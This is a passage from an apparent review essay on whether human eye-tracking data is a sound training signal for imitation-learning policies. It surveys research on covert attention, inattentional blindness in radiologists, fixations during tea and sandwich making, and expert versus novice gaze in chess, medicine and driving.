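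Researchers disagree about what people attend to when they look at a point between targets. Posner and colleagues held that attention can cover only adjoining parts of the visual field, so a person attending to the targets would also attend to the empty space between them. Fluharty and colleagues' gaze positions fit better with a separate spot of attention on each target. If attention does split this way, the person is attending to the targets but not to the point she is looking at.

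Saccades that land between two nearby objects give this view some support. Casteau and Smith report that just before such a saccade, people perceive slightly better at both objects but not at the point between them, though they note that other researchers interpret the results differently. Wollenberg's doctoral thesis likewise found that attention was divided equally between the two objects and absent from the place where the eyes landed.

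For gaze supervision, suppose a player is tracking three enemies at the corners of an equilateral triangle. She rests her eyes on the empty point in the middle, 4 degrees from each enemy. A piece of scenery that she is ignoring is also 4 degrees from that point, in another direction. At a distance *d* from the gaze point, the brightness of the gaze map as a share of its maximum is

$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

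where σ is the standard deviation of the spot. The table compares AGIL's spot with the wider one that Banayeeanzade and colleagues seem to have used.

| Place | Distance from gaze point | Brightness, σ = 1° | Brightness, σ = 4.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty middle | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Each enemy | 4° | 0.0003 | 0.70 |
| Ignored scenery | 4° | 0.0003 | 0.70 |
| Object at the edge of the screen | 10° | 0 | 0.10 |

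Both maps are brightest in the middle, where she is looking and where there is nothing. The narrow spot leaves out all three enemies. The wide spot includes them, but the scenery is just as bright, so we can't tell from the map what she was tracking and what she was ignoring. More frames won't help as long as her eyes stay in the middle. She would also produce the same map if she were watching two enemies on opposite sides of that point, or a single enemy in the middle.

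When a player keeps track of three enemies by looking at the space between them, it is wrong to infer that the player is attending to that space or ignoring the enemies. A system that crops the image closely around the gaze point would give its policy a sharp view of the background instead of the enemies.

### What people see from the corner of the eye

How well the player can monitor the enemies without looking at them depends on what she needs to know about them. *Unequal allocation of overt and covert attention in Multiple Object Tracking* (Hadjipanayi, Shimi and colleagues, 2022) summarizes experiments in which people tracked several moving objects and had to notice when one changed. People were slower to notice changes far from where they were looking. They detected changes in motion there just as accurately, but changes in form less accurately. In studies of simulated sports, people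 also used peripheral vision to detect both kinds of change.

A footballer could presumably notice from the corner of her eye that an opponent has started to run, but might have to look at him to see which way his foot is pointing. A driver's peripheral vision should be good enough to detect another car pulling out, but much less useful for reading a road sign. These examples are partly extrapolated from simple shapes on a screen, but they fit Ahlström and colleagues' example of the driver who follows the lane markings without looking at them.

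MacInnes and colleagues measured how seeing only part of a display affects visual search. Participants searched for a symbol in a grid of 24 items through a window either 5 or 9 degrees across. The window followed their eyes in some blocks of trials and their mouse in others. They answered about 90 milliseconds faster with the larger window. They were faster still with the whole screen visible, but they also missed the symbol more often.

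A window that follows the eyes limits a person's view roughly as cropping around the gaze point limits a policy's input. The smaller window added only about 3 per cent to a search that took 2.6 seconds. But these people could move the window to find what they needed. A policy trained on crops from someone else's gaze can't move the crop, and the person whose gaze set the crops could see the whole screen.

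### The gorilla in the lung scan

The best-known evidence for looking without seeing is a study in which Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist examined five CT scans made up of 100 to 500 images, with an average of ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

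Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds viewing the images that contained it, including time when their eyes were elsewhere on those images.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to a task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and notes that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to. The nodules were bright and the gorilla was dark, which may have made the gorilla harder to notice. People select what to attend to by appearance as well as location, but a gaze map records only where they looked.

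The radiologists' gaze wasn't necessarily misleading, though. A radiologist who looked at the gorilla may have been checking that part of the lung for nodules, as she should have been, and there was one nearby. The gaze map would correctly mark the place as worth checking, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she had taken in everything there.

A gorilla also has no bearing on the diagnosis, so a system that learned to ignore it would be no worse at diagnosis. Hults and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for nodules. The last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Some may never have looked at the mass, since it was outside the chest wall and they were searching inside. The mass may also not have been completely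 unexpected. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists are trained to find problems other than the one they are looking for.

Searching a place more thoroughly doesn't always help either. In another study in the review, radiologists examined abdominal scans after being told the patients were donating either a kidney or part of the liver. They searched that organ more thoroughly, but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. The study was small, with fewer than 20 people in each group.

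Researchers who study missed tumours often sort them by how long the radiologist fixated them. If she never fixated the tumour, the search failed. If she fixated it briefly, she probably didn't recognize it. If she fixated it for a long time, she may have considered it and wrongly decided it was harmless.

These errors would affect training data differently. A tumour she never looked at would be missing from both her report and the gaze map. One she examined at length and dismissed would be bright on the map, but she would have reported that part of the scan as healthy. A system trained on both the map and the report could learn to concentrate on such tumours and then label them healthy, as she did. The long fixation could still be useful if the developers used it as a sign to check the report.

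*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs taken from inside a car, each for 1.5 seconds, and judged whether the road was safe. Ten per cent didn't report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it. People might miss a child because they didn't look at her or because they looked and didn't notice her, and only an eye tracker could distinguish the two.

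Sometimes the eyes go to one thing while attention is on another. Casteau and Smith cite a study of brain activity in which people attended to the object they were searching for even when a conspicuous distractor drew their eyes. A gaze map from those trials would mark the distractor and omit the target. Casteau and Smith also describe patients with visual neglect, who fail to notice things on one side. Objects on that side drew the patients' eyes on 45 per cent of trials, but the patients were aware of the object on only about half of those trials. It is unclear whether their eyes reached the object.

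People can look at something without noticing it even when nothing unusual appears. Most readers have moved their eyes down a page while thinking about something else, then found they couldn't remember what it said. An eye tracker would still have recorded fixations on the words. The same can happen to a driver on a quiet road. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the demonstrator was distracted, but mind-wandering is hard to detect from outside if the driver's eyes stay on the road and the car stays in its lane.

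### Do the eyes and attention usually move together?

A supporter of gaze supervision could reply that many of these experiments prevent people from behaving normally. Posner's participants had to keep their eyes still, and Heyman's had no time to move them. People who are free to look around will usually look at what they are attending to because they see it better that way, and they have more reason to when the task is demanding.

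Hadjipanayi and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. In the first, 33 people tracked eight moving discs, four in each half of the screen. After six to eight seconds, all but one disc disappeared, and the participants indicated which way it had been heading. On some trials they knew beforehand that the remaining disc had a 70 per cent chance of being in a particular half. They looked at the likelier half more often and for longer, and their answers were more accurate there.

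In a second experiment, people had to keep their eyes on the centre in some trials. They still did better on the more likely half, so people can favour one area by covert attention alone. But the advantage was smaller than when they could move their eyes, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

Other research that Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite suggests that people look more directly at things as a task becomes harder. In a simulated air-traffic control task, people made more saccades when monitoring aircraft on a possible collision course. People tracking moving objects tend to rely on peripheral vision when there is little to track and to look at the objects themselves when there is more. They also make "rescue saccades", looking at a target when they might lose it, for instance because another object has come close.

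MacInnes and colleagues' search experiment had a similar result. A mouse-controlled window let people look in one place while uncovering another, which they did to some extent, but they took 340 milliseconds longer to answer than when the window followed their eyes. Using the mouse may itself have slowed them down. But in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people detected changes in a picture faster with the mouse, so separating gaze from the visible area seems to help in some tasks and hurt in others.

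This evidence makes gaze a reasonable guide to what people attend to most, but gives less reason to treat everything else as irrelevant. Hadjipanayi and colleagues' participants looked less at the half of the screen that was less likely to matter, yet they still needed to track the discs there because they were asked about one of them 30 per cent of the time.

Gaze may also be most informative when it is hardest to record. If people rely more on direct looks when a task is demanding, a driver's gaze should be more informative at a busy junction than on an empty road, but busy junctions are also where on-road recordings are least reliable.

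### What follows for each inference

When a person looks at a place, it is fairly safe to infer that she had some reason to look there. People generally attend to a place before they look at it, and they look more at areas that matter more. But even this inference fails when her eyes rest between several targets, follow a distractor or keep moving while she is thinking about something else. Inferring that she noticed and used what was there requires other evidence, and her actions can provide some. If drivers who look at a traffic light brake when it is red and not when it is green, they have evidently taken in its colour.

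Inferring that a person missed something because they didn't look at it is sound mainly for fine detail. A driver who never looked anywhere near a road sign can't have read its small print. But she could still have noticed a moving car, a lane marking or a light coming on, because people can detect all of these from the corner of the eye. They are most likely to do so when they are keeping track of several things or when the task is easy. A system that penalises attention outside the area a person looked at therefore risks suppressing information that the person was using.

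People can detect a light like the brake lamp without looking at it. Posner and colleagues' volunteers responded to small lights as far as 24 degrees from the point they were told to look at. A driver watching the road could probably notice a lamp come on in the dashboard below, so we can't tell from her gaze that she ignores it. The reason to think the lamp doesn't make her brake is that it comes on only after she has pressed the pedal, and a gaze map doesn't record that.

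## When people look at what a task needs

Gaze supervision assumes that what people attend to during a task is what the task needs. The best evidence for this comes from studies of people making tea or sandwiches, who look almost entirely at the things they are using. But these studies mostly counted how often people looked at things they didn't need. Inferring that a task doesn't need whatever people don't look at depends on how many useful things they never look at, and there is much less evidence on that.

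### From a painting to a cup of tea

The Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book appeared in English in 1967, recorded a person's eye movements over the painting *The Unexpected Visitor*. He asked a different question each time, such as how old the people were or how wealthy the family was, and where the person looked changed with the question. Land (2006), reviewing research on eye movements in everyday life, notes that the viewer also didn't look at parts of the painting that had no bearing on the question. In one recording, for example, the viewer never fixated the maid who opened the door.

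Yarbus's viewer had no task beyond looking. In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded three people making tea in a kitchen they had seen only once. A head-mounted camera showed where they looked to within about one degree, and a second camera filmed them from across the room. The researchers examined about 36,000 frames and divided the task into actions on single objects, such as lifting the kettle or turning on the tap. During these actions, fewer than 5 per cent of fixations were on irrelevant parts of the scene. Two fixations that seemed irrelevant were on the spot where the person was about to put down the kettle lid.

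That figure is for people whose hands are busy. While searching, they fixated many objects they never used, and one of them looked out of the window twice while waiting for the tap to run warm. A gaze map made from the whole recording would include all of this.

Hayhoe's research on people making peanut butter sandwiches gave a similar figure when there was little else on the table. In one experiment with four people, half the objects, including pliers and sticky tape, had nothing to do with sandwiches. According to Land, 52 per cent of the objects they fixated before starting were irrelevant, about what one would expect if they looked at everything indiscriminately. Once they started, the figure fell to 18 per cent.

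In *Coordinating vision and action in natural behaviour*, Scrafton, Stainer and Tatler had ten students make both tea and sandwiches, with the objects either all within reach or spread over two parts of a kitchen. The researchers counted looks, treating consecutive fixations on one object as a single look. A look ahead is a look at an object the person will use later.

| Task and layout | Looks at irrelevant objects | Looking time on irrelevant objects | Looks ahead |
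|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, within reach | 1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Sandwich, spread out | 10% | 2% | 24% |
| Tea, within reach | 6% | 3% | 40% |
| Tea, spread out | 18% | 7% | 39% |

Irrelevant objects account for a smaller share of looking time than of the number of looks. This helps gaze supervision, because a gaze map weights places by how long people look at them. The true rates of looking at irrelevant objects may be somewhat higher, though. When it was unclear which object a person was looking at, Scrafton and colleagues chose the one that best fitted what the person did next, and they didn't count looks at walls or doors.

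These studies call an object "irrelevant" if the person didn't use it for the task. Gaze supervision needs a stricter test, in which what the person looked at is relevant only if changing it would change what she should do. Land and colleagues examined 80 fixations that one person made while filling a kettle and switching it on. They could link 32 to a specific purpose and another 25 less clearly. Most of the other 23 were on parts of objects that played no direct part in the action (the far side of the kettle might be an example). Under the looser definition, those would still count as fixations on a relevant object.

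Some fixations may also be unnecessary. Land describes a woman who could not move her eyes and had to turn her head to look at things. She made tea at normal speed, with only a third as many head movements as other people make eye movements.

### What the fixations are for

Land and colleagues identified four functions of fixations:

- **Locating** fixations establish where something is for later use, as when someone notices the milk while looking for something else.
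- **Directing** fixations give the hand a target. This can be an object to pick up or an empty patch of worktop where the person will put something down.
- **Guiding** fixations help bring two objects together, such as the kettle and its lid, and there are usually several of them.
- **Checking** fixations monitor a condition, such as the water level in the kettle, until it is time to act.

Checking fixations suit gaze supervision best, because the person is looking at what determines the next action. In a locating fixation, the object is relevant to the task but not to what the person is doing now. In *Look ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, a study of people putting up a tent, only 35 per cent of looks ahead came within ten seconds of the person handling the object, and a quarter came more than 100 seconds before. If the policy learns to predict the current action from the current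 frame, these looks highlight objects that don't help it do so.

The eyes also move before the hands within a single action. On average, people in the tea study first looked at an object 0.56 seconds before their hand started to move towards it, and looked away 0.61 seconds before they had finished with it. At 20 frames a second, those 0.61 seconds are about 12 frames in which the hand is finishing one action while the eyes are on the next object. A gaze map that combines each frame with the four on either side would still include the old object in the first four of these frames, but would mark only the next object in the other eight.

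Shifting the gaze data by a fixed amount wouldn't solve this, because the lead varies. Scrafton and colleagues measured the time from the first look at an object until the hand touched it. They found 0.67 seconds for making tea and 0.55 for making sandwiches, but they cite an earlier sandwich study that found only 0.09. The lead also differed considerably between objects. According to Land, drivers on a winding road turn the wheel about 0.8 seconds after looking at a bend.

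### What else draws the eyes

A competing account holds that people look at whatever is salient, meaning whatever stands out. Models of salience score each part of an image by how much it differs from its surroundings in brightness, colour or orientation. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reports that these scores only weakly distinguish the places people fixate in photographs from other places, at 0.55 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models do worse when people are active. In a virtual world where people had to walk into some objects and avoid others, only 15 per cent of their fixations were on the background, while a salience model predicted more than 70 per cent.

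This is good news for gaze supervision, but nothing in the kitchen moved unless the tea makers moved it. Land and colleagues acknowledge that someone walking in would have drawn the tea makers' attention. In *Salient object changes influence overt attentional prioritization and object-based targeting in natural scenes*, Anderson and Donk (2017) changed an object while people studied a scene for a memory test. A change during a fixation attracted their eyes, even when it made the object less conspicuous.

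A brake lamp coming on is a sudden change of this kind and could draw a glance for that reason, contrary to Banayeeanzade and colleagues' assumption about the demonstrator's gaze. The gaze map would then mark the lamp in some of the frames where the driver is braking. Drivers who see the lamp every day probably learn to ignore it, though this is a guess.

Past rewards can have a similar effect. In *Reward grabs the eye* (2012), Theeuwes and Belopolsky found that objects that had earlier earned people a high payment drew their eyes more than objects that had earned a low one, even though neither still paid anything. A player might likewise look at a bonus item she doesn't intend to collect.

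People also look at more irrelevant things when they have something else on their mind. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) had people make tea and sandwiches while counting backwards in ones or threes. Counting in threes multiplied the odds that a fixation was on something irrelevant by about 2.8. In the two tea-making actions the researchers timed, it also reduced how far the eyes led the hand, from 0.18 to 0.08 seconds. Someone steering a two-armed robot through a headset may be under more strain than someone making tea, so she could look at irrelevant things more often too.

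Having too little to do can also affect where people look. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, showed 20 students videos of a motorway journey and asked them to act as if they were supervising an automated car. With no further task, the students tended to look at the speedometer when the road was fairly empty and little was happening. They may have looked at it because nothing else needed their attention, but a gaze map can't show that.

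### A place but not a property

Even when someone looks at the right object, the fixation doesn't show what they learned from it. Land describes a task in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They typically looked at a block in the pattern to get its colour, found a matching block, then looked at the pattern again to see where the block belonged. The two fixations on the pattern can land in the same place and produce the same gaze map, although the person needed the block's colour the first time and its position the second.

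In *What you see is what you need* (2003), Triesch, Ballard and colleagues tested how much people take in from an object they are handling. In a virtual-reality sorting task, they changed a property of the object while the person was moving it. The task made people look at the object just before and after the change, but they often noticed the change only if the property mattered for what they were doing at both times. Droll, Hayhoe and Sullivan had people sort virtual bricks and likewise found that they often missed changes to the brick in their hand, and that this depended on whether the changed feature mattered for the sorting.

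One patch of an image can contain both the property a policy should respond to and another that accompanies it. Suppose all the red lights in the training videos are at a junction with a particular kind of pole, and the green lights are at other junctions. A driver looks at the light for its colour. Training on her gaze directs the policy to the right patch, but the policy can still learn to brake for the pole. Gaze can help with causal confusion when the cause and the misleading cue are in different places, like the traffic light and the brake lamp, but it can't separate them when they are in the same patch.

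### Relevant things that get no look

People don't always look at relevant things whose location they remember, so some of these are missing from the gaze record. One of the tea makers noticed the sweeteners twice while looking around and needed them 68 seconds after the second time. Land and colleagues report that a single large saccade then moved his eyes most of the way back to them. When he put them back five seconds later, he looked at exactly the right point on the shelf, so he evidently knew their location throughout without having to look at it.

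But people don't rely on memory more than they have to. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz found that people copying a pattern of blocks preferred to keep looking back at it, although they could easily have memorized several blocks at a time. He concludes that they weigh the effort of remembering against the effort of looking. The gaze record should therefore be more complete when looking is easy, such as when everything is on one table.

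Touch can also replace looking. The tea makers rarely looked at their hands or at things they were already holding. One kept a hand on the tap and adjusted it several times while watching the water run into the kettle. The same person took the lid off the teapot while looking around the room. In the sandwich study, people made 13 per cent of their reaches without a look to guide them, mostly when putting something down.

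Gaze also misses things that people see with peripheral vision, and a steering experiment that Land describes gives unusually direct evidence of this. In a simple driving simulator, he and a colleague hid all but a short stretch of the road edge, either far ahead or near the car. With only the far stretch visible, people matched the curve of the road well but couldn't keep their place in the lane, while with only the near stretch, they stayed in the lane but steered jerkily. With both stretches visible, they steered as well as when they could see the whole road. Drivers rarely look at the near stretch, but removing it made their steering worse, so it was relevant in the strict sense.

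### Working out the task from the gaze

If gaze follows the task, we should be able to tell what someone is trying to do from their eye movements. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested this in *Reconsidering Yarbus* (2012). People looked at photographs for ten seconds each, either to memorize the picture or to judge which decade it came from, how well the people in it knew each other, or how wealthy those people were. A program trained on the eye movements could identify the photograph and the viewer better than chance, but not the task. Human judges who saw the eye paths also failed to identify the task.

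Borji and Itti replied in *Defending Yarbus* (2014). They reanalysed the same data with a different program and identified the task 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They also had 21 people look at 15 pictures with Yarbus's seven questions in mind, and identified the question 24 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

Both teams analysed the same recordings, so their disagreement is partly about method. Borji and Itti's program combined many weak rules, which can pick up a faint pattern that a simpler analysis misses. The teams also disagree about how much information would be enough to show that Yarbus was right. Borji and Itti's result is very unlikely to be luck, but their program was still wrong about two times out of three.

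The choice of tasks probably made it harder to identify the task from gaze. Someone judging wealth and someone judging friendship both need to look at the people in the photograph. Their gaze could be relevant without revealing which question they were answering, so a failure to identify the task isn't evidence against gaze supervision, where the task is already known. The task's effect is easier to detect when we know what people were looking at. *Quantifying task-related gaze* (Walter, Freeman and Bex, 2024) compared the names of objects in ten scenes with the task viewers had in mind, and found that closeness in meaning captured the effect of the task on gaze.

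Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, instead used the task to predict the gaze. They trained versions of their gaze model SCOUT with and without information about what the driver was doing. The table gives the divergence of each model's predictions from recorded gaze on the corrected DR(eye)VE data, where lower is better. ViNet is an earlier model they trained on the same data.

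| Model | All frames | Yielding, no traffic lights | Right of way at a roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNet | 1.21 | 2.58 | 1.78 |
| SCOUT, video only | 1.08 | 3.11 | 1.26 |
| SCOUT, video only, unusual frames sampled more often | 1.01 | 2.62 | 1.51 |
| SCOUT with the current action | 0.97 | 2.42 | 1.29 |
| SCOUT with the next manoeuvre, distance to the junction and priority | 0.92 | 2.09 | 1.43 |

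The headline improvement over ViNet is 24 per cent, but nearly half of that comes from the better video model. Compared with the best version that used only video, adding task information improved the overall score by about 9 per cent. The gain was larger where drivers had to yield at a junction without lights, because the video alone gives little sign that a driver is about to check the side road. Information about the next manoeuvre helped more than information about the current action, as expected if gaze precedes action. At roundabouts where the driver had right of way, the best version with task information did worse than the video-only model, apparently because it had learned to predict glances at the edges of the road whether or not the driver needed to check them.

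These results show that the task affects where drivers look, as well as what is in the picture. They don't show that everything a driver looks at is relevant, since correctly predicting a habitual but useless glance would also improve the model's score.

### What the rates imply

The kitchen studies measured how often people look at irrelevant things. An imagined example can show what this means for the two inferences. A sandwich maker needs 10 of the 20 objects on a table, and 18 per cent of her fixations are on objects she doesn't need, as in the experiment with the pliers. The example also assumes that she never looks at 20 per cent of the objects she needs, and that every object she looks at gets the same number of fixations.

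She then looks at 8 of the 10 needed objects. These make up 82 per cent of everything she looks at, so she also looks at 8 × 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 1.8 objects that she doesn't need. That leaves 2 needed and 8.2 unneeded objects that she never looks at, so an object she doesn't look at is unneeded 8.2 / 10.2 ≈ 80 per cent of the time.

In general, let *R* be the number of needed objects, *U* the number of unneeded ones, *f* the share of fixations on unneeded objects and *m* the share of needed objects that get no look. The first probability is 1 − *f*, and the second is

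$$P(\text{irrelevant} \mid \text{not looked at}) = \frac{U - x}{U - x + mR}, \qquad x = \frac{f}{1-f}\,(1-m)\,R$$

where *x* is the number of unneeded objects that she looks at. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | *R* / *U* | *f* | *m* | Looked at, so relevant | Not looked at, so irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich table | 10 / 10 | 18% | 20% | 82% | 80% |
| Fewer stray looks | 10 / 10 | 5% | 20% | 95% | 83% |
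| More needed objects missed | 10 / 10 | 18% | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| More clutter | 10 / 90 | 18% | 20% | 82% | 98% |
| A single frame | 10 / 10 | 18% | 92% | 82% | 52% |

Reducing stray looks from 18 to 5 per cent makes it much safer to infer that what people look at is relevant to the task. It barely affects the inference that what they don't look at is irrelevant, which depends mainly on *m*, and the kitchen studies weren't designed to measure *m*. The well-known figure of under 5 per cent therefore gives little reason to rule out things people didn't look at.

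The 98 per cent in the cluttered case is less impressive than it seems, because 90 per cent of the objects were irrelevant already. A system that ignored everything she hadn't looked at would still lose 2 of the 10 things she needed. In the last row, the system uses only one frame, in which she looks at one object. The objects she isn't looking at are then barely more likely to be irrelevant than the 50 per cent base rate. Inferring that an object is irrelevant because she didn't look at it requires gaze from a longer period, but combining more frames also brings in looks that belong to earlier or later actions.

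Gaze is most reliable as supervision for tasks in which people handle one object at a time, especially if nothing else is moving and everything is within easy view. Making a sandwich is one such task, as are many of the jobs that researchers give robot arms. Gaze is less reliable for assembly with long gaps between steps, because people look around and plan ahead. In driving, it is less safe to infer that something doesn't matter because the driver didn't look at it, since drivers have to keep track of several things at once and use some of them without looking. The same is probably true of fast video games with many moving objects.

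To measure *m* for a task, researchers would have to change or remove things one by one and see whether people act differently, as the steering experiment did with the road edge. Gaze was supposed to make such interventions unnecessary, although a small study of each task might be enough.

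## Expert and novice gaze

In the kitchen studies, it hardly mattered whose gaze was recorded, because almost anyone can make a sandwich. It matters more in driving or reading X-rays, where a novice may look in the wrong places. Experts look at relevant things more than novices do, and find them sooner. But experts also take in more without looking directly at it, so a record of their gaze can leave out more of the information they used.

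### What differs on average

Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, combined 65 publications on eye movements and skill in sport, medicine, transport and other fields. They covered 819 experts and 893 novices, but the average study had only about a dozen of each. The table converts their correlations into the chance that a randomly chosen expert differs from a randomly chosen novice in the direction stated, where 50 per cent means no difference. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

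| Compared with a novice, an expert… | Data sets | Correlation with expertise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixates relevant areas more often | 8 | 0.53 | 81% |
| fixates irrelevant areas less often | 3 | −0.31 | 68% |
| has longer fixations on relevant areas | 15 | 0.27 | 65% |
| has shorter fixations on irrelevant areas | 8 | −0.43 | 75% |
| reaches a relevant area sooner | 7 | −0.31 | 68% |
| makes longer saccades | 8 | 0.30 | 67% |
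| has shorter fixations overall | 44 | −0.09 | 55% |
| makes fewer fixations overall | 43 | −0.04 | 52% |

On this evidence, an expert's gaze map should mark relevant areas more strongly than a novice's. But the rows about relevance come from few studies, and the one on how often people fixate irrelevant areas covers only 65 people. Gegenfurtner and colleagues broke down results by field only for the overall number and length of fixations, where the pattern was weak and inconsistent. Experts' fixations were somewhat shorter than novices' in transport (−0.19) and about the same length in sport (−0.02).

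Later reviews disagree about whether experts and novices fixate differently. *Differences in visual search behavior between expert and novice individual sports athletes* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 studies and found that experts make fewer and longer fixations, on fewer places. *Differences in visual search behavior between expert and novice team sports athletes* (2022) found no clear distinction between the groups. It suggests that good players may adapt their gaze to each situation, and that averaging over situations hides this. It would therefore be unwise to choose demonstrators by how long or how often they fixate.

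*The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance* (Brams, Ziv and colleagues, 2019) reviews 73 studies and concludes that the main skill experts develop in most fields is attending selectively to what matters. The exception was medicine, where experts stood out more for taking in a wider area at once.

In one of the reviewed studies, novices returning badminton serves looked at the shuttle more than international players did, and the experts' successful returns were associated with looking at the racket. In a basketball study, 17 experts remembered the positions of attacking players better than 17 novices, although the two groups divided their looking time similarly. In a gymnastics study, international judges caught more errors than less experienced judges but spent less time looking at those errors. A gaze map, which measures looking time, would mark those errors more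 faintly for the better judges.

### Chess players look between the pieces

Chess is useful for comparing expert and novice gaze because it has an official rating system and researchers can control which pieces matter. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, made two versions of each of eight chess problems, identical except that a bishop in one was a knight in the other. The swap changed the best move, so the region that mattered in one version was irrelevant in the other. Seventeen experts and 24 unrated club players each solved one version of every problem.

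In Sheridan and Reingold's study, the experts found the best move 93 per cent of the time and the novices 52 per cent. When they answered correctly, both groups spent more time on the relevant region over the whole problem, but only the experts favoured it from the start. On their first visit to a region, the experts made an average of 2.19 fixations if it was relevant and 1.39 if it wasn't, while the novices made 2.05 and 1.98.

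Expert gaze is clearly the better label here, especially for a policy that learns from single frames, since some frames come from before the novice has worked out where to look. When novices got the answer right, their gaze over the whole problem was still informative. Discarding failed demonstrations, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did, may therefore reduce the disadvantage of using less skilled people.

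Other chess experiments show that expert gaze can leave out pieces the expert is using to make a decision. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) showed 40 people a three-by-three board with a king and one or two pieces that might be attacking it, and asked whether the king was in check. Participants started each trial with their eyes on the centre square, which was always empty. The experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9 per cent of trials, compared with 1.6 per cent for novices, and were faster and more accurate overall. When they did move their eyes, they looked directly at the pieces less often than novices did.

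In a trial without eye movements, the gaze map is a single spot on an empty square. The board was 9 degrees wide and the king was always in a corner, about 4.2 degrees from the centre. With AGIL's one-degree spot, the king gets about 0.01 per cent of the maximum brightness. With the wide spot that Banayeeanzade and colleagues seem to have used for Atari, the king gets 67 per cent, but so does every other corner, even an empty one.

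Experts don't seem to have better peripheral vision in general. In another experiment, Reingold and colleagues hid the pieces outside a circular window that followed the player's gaze, and adjusted the window's size until it barely slowed the player down. Experts needed a much larger window than other players when the position came from a real game. When the researchers shuffled the same pieces among the same squares, the difference disappeared. An expert's gaze may therefore be closest to a novice's in unfamiliar situations.

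Experts can also take in pieces they are trying to ignore. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) describes experiments in which a cue told players which of two possible attackers to judge. Unlike novices, experts gained nothing from the cue, and when the uncued piece was giving check, it interfered with their answers about the cued one. A piece can evidently affect an expert's decision even when she has no reason to look at it.

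Most of these experiments used small or artificial displays. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 58 men wearing eye-tracking glasses at a real board. The players had up to 150 seconds to find a forced checkmate, which took one move in the easiest puzzle and six in the hardest.

| Puzzles | Experts: fixations on empty squares | Novices: fixations on empty squares | Experts: solved | Novices: solved |
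|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 51% | 97% | 57% |
| Medium | 72% | 58% | 99% | 29% |
| Difficult | 49% | 50% | 61% | 3% |

On the easy and medium puzzles, experts looked at empty squares more than novices did. This can be a sign of peripheral vision, but an empty square also matters if a piece needs to move there. The difference disappeared on the difficult puzzles, perhaps because even the experts had to examine individual pieces. That would fit the evidence that people look more directly at things as a task gets harder.

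Küchelmann and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the groups looked at the squares involved in the checkmate during the first five seconds of the easy puzzles. The experts were far more likely to solve these puzzles, so they must have understood more from similar fixations or reasoned better about what they saw.

Expert gaze can be a better label in some ways and a worse one in others within the same few seconds. Küchelmann et al. and Sheridan and Reingold both describe an earlier experiment in which chess players chose the best move in several positions. In their first five fixations, experts looked at empty squares more than intermediate players did, but also aimed a greater share of their fixations at relevant pieces.

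### Radiologists and the first glance

Sheridan and Reingold cite a 1975 study in which expert radiologists detected abnormalities in chest X-rays shown for 200 milliseconds. That is about the length of one fixation, too short to search the image. A gaze map would mark where the radiologist was looking when the X-ray appeared, even if she noticed an abnormality elsewhere.

One explanation, known as the holistic model, is that an expert first gets an overall impression of the image and then looks at whatever seems wrong. Brams and colleagues found stronger support for this model in medicine than in other fields. They also cite research in which experts looked at less of a chest X-ray than novices did because they knew where lung cancer was likely to be. (The wider view has its limits, as the radiologists who missed the gorilla showed.)

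An expert's later fixations are probably a better label than a novice's for training a system to find abnormalities, because experts reach the right place sooner. The rest of the expert's gaze map is riskier to use. Suppose an expert sees at a glance that the lower left lung is healthy and never looks at it directly. Her gaze map will show no fixations there because this patient had nothing wrong in that area, but a system that learns to ignore it may miss a tumour there in the next patient. A novice who checks the whole lung would at least leave a record that the area needs checking.

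Experts don't always look at fewer places, however. *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation* compared people reading electrocardiograms, which show the heart's electrical activity as a set of separate traces. Experts reached the diagnostic regions sooner and made fewer fixations in each one, but they made more fixations in total because they checked more of the relevant traces. Their gaze maps would cover more of the relevant areas but show less time on each. A gaze loss that rewards a network for matching the map's brightness could give too little weight to the areas experts checked quickly.

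### Drivers with and without experience

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, report that new drivers are in a disproportionate share of crashes, partly because they finish driving school without the visual skills they need. This is a good reason not to use beginners' gaze to teach a driving policy where to look for hazards.

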